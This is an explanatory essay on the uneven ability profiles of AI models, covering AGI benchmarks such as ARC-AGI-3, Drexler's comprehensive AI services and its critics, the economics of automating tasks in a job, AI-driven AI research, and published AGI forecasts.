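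GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57% (58% in an earlier version of the paper), but the gains were uneven. Mathematics rose from 4 points to 10 and reasoning about new problems from 0 to 7, while speed stayed at 3, accurate retrieval at 4, and storing long-term memories at 0. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but, unlike a schoolchild, could not remember a lesson the next day.

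That is clearly not an ordinary human profile, and a machine with a human's pattern of abilities would find the test easy. The test's list of abilities, drawn from human psychology, also caps each one at 10 points, so the scores can't show how far a machine exceeds people, and they make GPT-5's profile look more even than it is. GPT-5 scored 9 points for general knowledge, but a somewhat less knowledgeable system might have scored the same.

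*The shape of AGI*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, predicted that this kind of unevenness would last. GPT-4 did better than most students on many school examinations, but it lost at noughts and crosses and failed to detect that it had lost. The essay predicted that developers would fix many such failures, but that the mixture of skills would stay unlike a person's, because a language model learns from the writing of all humanity rather than simulating any one human. A system at "50% human performance" would be better than people at some parts of a job and worse at others.

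### ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent example of a gap closing is ARC-AGI-3, a later version of Chollet's ARC puzzles. In the earlier versions, test-takers saw a few examples of a pattern and had to produce the next case. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading AI models, at 0.50%.

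By then, leading models were programming and doing mathematics at a level few people reach, so a test that was easy for humans and nearly impossible for AI was strong evidence against a human-like profile of abilities. That evidence soon weakened as AI scores rose. The foundation recorded 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and in September it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

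The two scores are for the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses. A harness is the program that shows the model the screen, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and the foundation treats this as the score to use for comparisons. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which let it use features OpenAI had designed for managing the record of earlier play.

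The lower figure is better for comparing Astra with Claude, because it would be unfair to let only one model use its own software. But OpenAI's software is part of a real system, so the higher figure is more relevant to whether an AI system can now play these games. The large difference also suggests that much of Astra's remaining trouble was keeping track of what it had already tried. If so, its weakness was related to the memory problems that Hendrycks and colleagues had found in GPT-5, and ordinary software around the model could make up for much of it.

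OpenAI says that Astra has saturated the test, so there is almost nothing left for the test to measure. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Chollet's own distinction between skill and the ability to acquire skill is a reason for caution, because developers can practise on similar games once a test is public. A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months could come from a better general ability to explore, practice with this kind of game, or both. Only new kinds of test could separate these explanations.

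### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI has already reached human-level intelligence, despite its remaining gaps. Nobody expects one person to be good at everything, they reason, so it is unfair to demand this of a machine. They add that an intelligent system needn't be perfect or resemble a human. In their view, current language models have enough breadth and depth of ability to count as generally intelligent if individual people do.

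Critics reply that current systems' abilities are uneven. By the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 was a little over halfway to AGI, and a system without lasting memory fails a requirement that nearly every adult meets. Hassabis had also said at Davos that current systems were nowhere near AGI.

A human case supports Chen and colleagues on memory. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, and nobody concluded that he had stopped being intelligent. A person can therefore have general intelligence, in the ordinary sense of the term, despite a severe gap in one ability. But Molaison needed care for the rest of his life. An employer who wants an AI system to learn a job over several months has good reason to care about such a gap, whether or not the system counts as generally intelligent.

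"Human-level" can mean having general intelligence, having a human-like profile of abilities, or reaching human level in every ability, and much of the disagreement disappears when these are kept apart. Chen and colleagues have a strong case that current models have general intelligence. They don't claim that the models have a human-like profile, and the evidence is clearly against that. The critics are right that the models of 2025 were not at human level in every ability, because GPT-5 had at least one ability far below a human's.

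### Whether there has been a human-like stage

Language models have not gone through a human-like stage so far. In 2023, GPT-4 passed examinations but lost at noughts and crosses. In 2025, GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories. In March 2026, the best models could hardly begin games that people solve without instructions. At each point, the models were ahead of most people in some abilities and far behind nearly everyone in others. The weaknesses shrank each time, but the strengths also kept growing.

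Some gaps in AI's abilities have closed late and others may still be open, so it is too early to say that AI has skipped the human-like stage. One would expect this pattern if a shared ability raises many skills together, but some skills start much further back or depend on something the usual training doesn't provide, such as lasting memory. If the remaining gaps close in the same way, the resulting machine will be human-level across all skills but not human-like.

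Developers could still produce a human-like system in other ways, such as by copying a brain or deliberately limiting a stronger system. A different training method might also bring abilities up more evenly. The history of language models covers only a few years and one broad family of designs, so it is weak evidence about those possibilities, though better evidence about the path most developers are on. ARC-AGI-3 also shows that gaps that remain late in development can close fast, so it is risky to conclude from one missing human skill that machines are far from matching people at the rest.

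## What users need and what forecasts should track

A machine may nearly match people at every skill but one, and the missing skill can still cost its buyer a great deal, because most jobs need several skills and a person has to supply whatever the machine can't. This gives companies an economic reason to want an AI with as broad a range of skills as a person.

### A job of ten tasks

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take an hour each, and a worker has to finish each one before starting the next. If an AI does k of the tasks instantly, the job takes 10 − k hours instead of 10, so it goes faster by a factor of

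10 / (10 − k).

| Tasks the AI does | Hours left for a person | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.11 times |
| 5 | 5 | 2 times |
| 8 | 2 | 5 times |
| 9 | 1 | 10 times |
| 10 | 0 | no human limit |

Automating each task saves the same hour, but the later ones speed up the job more. Automating the first makes the job 11% faster, while going from eight automated tasks to nine doubles its speed. Once the tenth is automated, the firm can do as many jobs as it has computers for, however few people it employs.

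MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Writing code is one stage of making software, and people probably still do much of the rest.

The example favours an AI that is human-level at every task in the job, but that AI needn't be human-like. An AI that does a task instantly is far better at it than any person. A human-like AI would spend an hour on each task, so the job would still take ten hours. A company might still buy it because it could cost less than an employee and the company could run a thousand copies, but neither advantage comes from having a human's weaknesses. The AI also doesn't need to do every cognitive task. One that did all ten tasks in bookkeeping would remove the human bottleneck there even if it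 failed at unrelated tasks. A broader AI is useful when one product has to serve many kinds of job, or when a job keeps producing tasks that nobody listed.

Employers can also change the job to suit the machine. If the AI does nine of the ten tasks in a ten-hour job in negligible time, and the firm simplifies the tenth so that it takes a person six minutes, the job gets done 100 times faster without the AI becoming more capable. Supermarkets did something similar when they put barcodes on tins instead of waiting for machines that could recognise products by sight. This doesn't always work, because the last human task is sometimes checking the other nine, which may take longer as the machine does more.

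### Drexler's AI services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks AI could do all ten tasks, and every other task in the economy, without any single machine that does them all. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI as a collection of services. Each service does a bounded job, such as translating a document, and larger services combine smaller ones. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers would have separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and working out what people mean.

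The collection becomes general because some of the services develop new services. When a customer wants something that no existing service does, the development services interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest designs, build and test one, and then monitor and upgrade it. Drexler argues that these are tasks like any other, so if AI can gradually speed up all human tasks, it can speed up AI development too. The builder in the tool-making argument could therefore be a network of programs guided by people, and wouldn't have to resemble a person.

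Drexler thinks general-purpose AI agents would offer buyers "no compelling value" beyond what separate AI services could provide. People want AI to do particular tasks, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. A translation program doesn't need to be able to develop AI, and leaving that ability out makes the program easier to test. Separate services can also check one another's work. A service with a narrow task may still draw on broad knowledge. Drexler thinks a translation program could benefit from a deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, even though it only translates text.

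Some of this is true by definition. Drexler intends "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" to cover as much as "general" does in AGI, and he counts coordination as one more service, so the model includes anything an AGI could do. Opponents have to argue that a collection of services would be impractical or would cost more than a unified system.

His claim is also more about value than about what developers will do. He expected that somebody would probably build AGI unless others prevented it, because so many people dream of doing so.

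### Coordination and unforeseen tasks

Richard Ngo, who discussed these ideas with Drexler several times, agreed with many of them. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he expected AI services to be able to replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He doubted whether separate services could keep competing once unified systems became possible.

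Many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his essay, Ngo noticed that he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and background reading and changed as he wrote. It is hard to see how an "understanding" service could pass that impression to an "essay-writing" service. Even rare losses would add up. If ten services do a job in sequence, and each of the nine hand-offs loses something essential 3% of the time, about 24% of the jobs go wrong (1 − 0.97^9). Ngo objected to people having to specify what each part of a system does and how the parts communicate, not to the system having parts, since systems that learn this for themselves already tended to perform better.

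He also pointed out that people reuse the same faculties for most of what they do. If a hundred services all need to understand plain English and basic physics, one system that learns these once should be cheaper than a hundred that each learn them. A system that could also pick up new tasks quickly without retraining, as people do, would be cheaper still, and it would look much more like AGI than like a service.

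Unforeseen tasks are the hardest problem for Drexler. Something has to decide which services to combine for such a task, and Ngo thought this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. Drexler can answer that the overseer is itself a set of bounded services, but this again raises the question of whether the work can be divided among such services. If no suitable service exists yet, his development services can build one, but only when there is time.

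None of Ngo's points requires a human profile, any more than the tool-making argument does.

By 2023, language models had changed the argument about cost. Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, took Drexler's report to suggest that developers would train a new model for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. He uses invented prices to show why this would be wasteful. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion. If developers instead spend $999 billion on a general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all hundred cost about $1.1 trillion. Developers would then go quickly from automating almost no tasks to automating almost all of them.

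Barnett still expects specialised AIs, because a large general model costs more to run than a small one. A company might adapt a general model to translation and then shrink it, but an AI that runs a company may need the general model's full range of abilities.

In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler concedes that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thinks this weakens, "significantly (but not decisively)", his earlier argument that general agents would be more complicated to build. He also thinks language models suggest that general agents are easier to achieve than people had thought, and he still expects developers to build them. But he knows of no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable than a group of task-focused systems,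 and he observes that general ability makes specialists easier to produce. His later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* still describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity".

In the discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a commenter argued that the field had moved away from Drexler's modular world, since a few companies each had one big model whose copies had the same memories and mostly the same values. Barnett replied that GPT-4 did bounded jobs for customers and didn't act as one entity. Both descriptions fit, because developers were making a few general systems that customers used as services.

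### What the laboratories say they want

The laboratories describe a broader target than most of their customers need. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, summarizes the leading companies' stated goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the highest levels of creativity. No single person has all of those capabilities, so his definition sets a very demanding standard for human-level AI.

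OpenAI's nearest dated goal is much narrower than human-like general intelligence. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The goal covers one demanding occupation, which OpenAI chose because success would speed up its other work.

The products companies had built by 2026 fall between the two pictures. Most of the main ones are general models with uneven abilities, which Drexler hadn't predicted in 2019, but customers mostly use them for particular jobs, as he had predicted. The products support Ngo and Barnett's account of how developers get breadth cheaply. They are weaker evidence about what buyers want, because a customer who uses a general model only for programming may have bought it just because it was the best one available for that.

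### How long it takes to cross the human range

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. "Human level" in chess was therefore more like a long period than the single point forecasters often have in mind when they ask when AI will reach it. Scott Alexander discusses Grace's finding in his essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*.

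Grace found that in field after field, computers took decades to get from mediocre to outstanding by human standards. Alexander had expected the opposite because he found Yudkowsky's argument persuasive. Yudkowsky argues that the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee, so an AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might pass from ordinary person to Einstein almost overnight. Go seemed to fit this argument, since programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating Lee Sedol in about six months. But Grace found that Go programs had also improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo.

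One explanation is that human brains aren't designed for chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose powerful computer is locked so that it runs only *Minecraft*. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks in the game, and it does a couple of sums per second. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and a few may be much better than others at using the brain's full power. Alexander says driving is a problem for this explanation. It uses abilities that people do seem designed for, such as recognising objects and steering around them, yet when he wrote, self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

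"Human level" may be an average of very uneven abilities. A self-driving car reacts faster than any person but copes worse with ice or animals on the road. Alexander accepts this but finds it odd that the average so often falls within the human range. A commenter, alexsloat, gives what looks like the right explanation. People only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance, so nobody holds one between an accountant and a spreadsheet. The tasks on which machines are recorded as taking a long time to pass through the human range are therefore not a fair sample of all tasks.

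Alexander also considers the possibility that the human range really is enormous. On a made-up scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A steadily improving AI would then make most of its progress between the chimpanzee and Einstein, and would take a long time to cross that range.

None of these explanations implies that going from beginner to world champion level always takes fifty years. Computers were slow for most of the fifty years it took in chess, and another commenter, cnq7, points out that a program which examines every continuation needs exponentially more computing to look further ahead. General language models have since gone from beginners to strong amateurs at chess in about a year. Still, a forecast of human-level performance has to specify the level of human skill, because the time between surpassing a beginner and surpassing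 the world champion can be anywhere from months to half a century.

### Asking about particular abilities

A forecaster can avoid some of this by asking when AI will be able to do the particular thing that matters. People worry or hope that AI will speed up research, transform the economy, or become able to seize power, and some ask when it might deserve moral consideration. These depend on different abilities. An AI that automated 80% of jobs would disrupt a society even if it could not speed up research or seize power. An AI that could break into computer systems unaided might be able to threaten people long before it could run a kitchen. Most people give some moral weight to animals, which fail nearly every test of human-level ability.

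An AI's failure at some human skill is reassuring only if the feared outcome requires that skill, and it is easy to misjudge what an outcome requires. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* observes that AI solved several of the field's "grand challenges" with systems far less general than people had thought necessary. An AI can also make up for weakness in one skill with strength in another. A human researcher needs good judgement about which ideas to pursue, because each takes months to test. An AI with enough computing power to test a thousand ideas at once might get by with much worse judgement.

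Human-level ability in every area is still a useful upper bound and a convenient shorthand. A machine that can do everything people can do can also do whatever turns out to matter, so forecasters don't have to know in advance which abilities those are. But a forecaster who waits for this threshold will learn about some consequences after they have happened.

### AI that does AI research

The ability to do AI research is the main example of a narrower ability that could matter before human-like general intelligence does. If AI systems could improve AI without people, the improved systems might have whatever abilities the first ones lacked. Laboratories have therefore begun to measure how much of this research their models do.

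*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure covers only one task, so it doesn't show that AI research is close to full automation. If writing code took up a fifth of the work of AI research and became instantaneous, the research would go only 1.25 times as fast.

Anthropic published a second, broader measure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so errors in their judgement could affect the result.

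OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

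METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's figures rise from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its current set of tasks can't measure them well. Someone also still has to catch the model's failures, since it fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon.

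In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general failure rate, but they suggest that choosing a sound approach and recognising a good answer had not yet been automated. The ten-task example shows how much a few such tasks can hold back the whole job.

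*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that fully automating research and development is not sufficient for superintelligence across all domains. One obstacle could be measurement. An automated laboratory can quickly check whether a new model is better at programming, but it may have to wait years to find out whether the model gives better advice on running a school, and faster research doesn't shorten that wait.

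### What the forecasts ask for

Published forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because they are about different events. The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions. An early wording of the easier one, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, requires a system to pass four tests:

- hold a conversation well enough to win one of the prizes in a Turing test competition, in which judges try to tell machines from people
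- score at least 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

The harder question requires an AI system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine, according to the question's mirror on a prediction market, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Longterm Wiki lists the other requirements: assembling a detailed model of a Ferrari, averaging 90% on a broad test of academic knowledge with at least 75% in every subject, and getting 90% of a set of programming problems right at the first attempt.

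Both questions favour human-like AI in a way that the economic argument doesn't. To pass a Turing test, a machine has to hide any ability that would give it away, such as multiplying large numbers instantly. Both questions also require a unified system, and the early wording rules out a collection of specialised parts put together for the tests. Drexler's services could do most of the world's work without meeting this condition. An AI that did every office job but couldn't control a robot would also fail the harder question, because it couldn't do the Ferrari task.

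The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much higher standard of performance, requiring AGI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Impacts asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labour". The first arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second when they can do the same for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers to the 2023 survey.

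| Forecast | Who answered | When | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | about 1,800 forecasters | 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, harder question | about 1,900 forecasters | 2026 | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | people with strong forecasting records | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
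| AI Impacts, every task | AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | AI researchers | 2023 | 2116 |

The Institute's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80%. If half of that probability falls before 2050, they give AGI roughly a 40% chance by then, so their overall median would be later than 2050. The Metaculus forecasts are very uncertain. For the harder question, the middle half of the distribution runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

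Comparing forecasts from the same group helps to isolate the effect of the definition. On Metaculus, the median date is a little over three years later for the harder tests. In the AI Impacts survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks made the median 69 years later. Occupations are made up of tasks, so automating every occupation can't be harder than automating every task. People seem to imagine something different when they are asked about occupations, so the survey's dates reflect its wording as much as any settled view of AI.

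The effect of who answers is harder to isolate. Experts and strong forecasters gave the Institute dates only three years apart for the same definition. But Hassabis, whose definition of AGI is at least as demanding, gave Kahn's business readers a much earlier estimate in January 2026, saying it was "five to 10 years" away. He knows more than most people about unreleased systems, and he also runs a company that benefits from optimism. The prediction market that copied Metaculus's harder question has shown an expected date of early 2036, compared with Metaculus's 2030. However, the market's figure is an average, and a few very late dates can pull an average well past the median.

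Forecasts also change quickly. On 20 June 2026, Metaculus's forecast for the easier question was June 2028, more than nine months later than its most recent value. The median had earlier been January 2026, which The Decoder described as about 25 years sooner than the forecast from early 2020. January 2026 passed without the question being resolved, so forecasters were probably much too late in 2020 and then somewhat too early. Respondents to the 2023 survey might well give different dates now.

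The forecasting group AI Futures uses a milestone closer to the research measures, an "automated coder" that could take over all the programming at an AI company. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to about 2,000 hours, a working year, in the second half of 2028. An automated coder might need a shorter horizon, because programmers can divide a year's work into smaller pieces, or a longer one, because an AI that succeeds only half the time can't replace a staff.

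The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. That date is almost two years before the median forecast for Metaculus's harder question. The two forecasts are compatible, because an AI could design a better AI without being able to build a model Ferrari or pass for a human in conversation.
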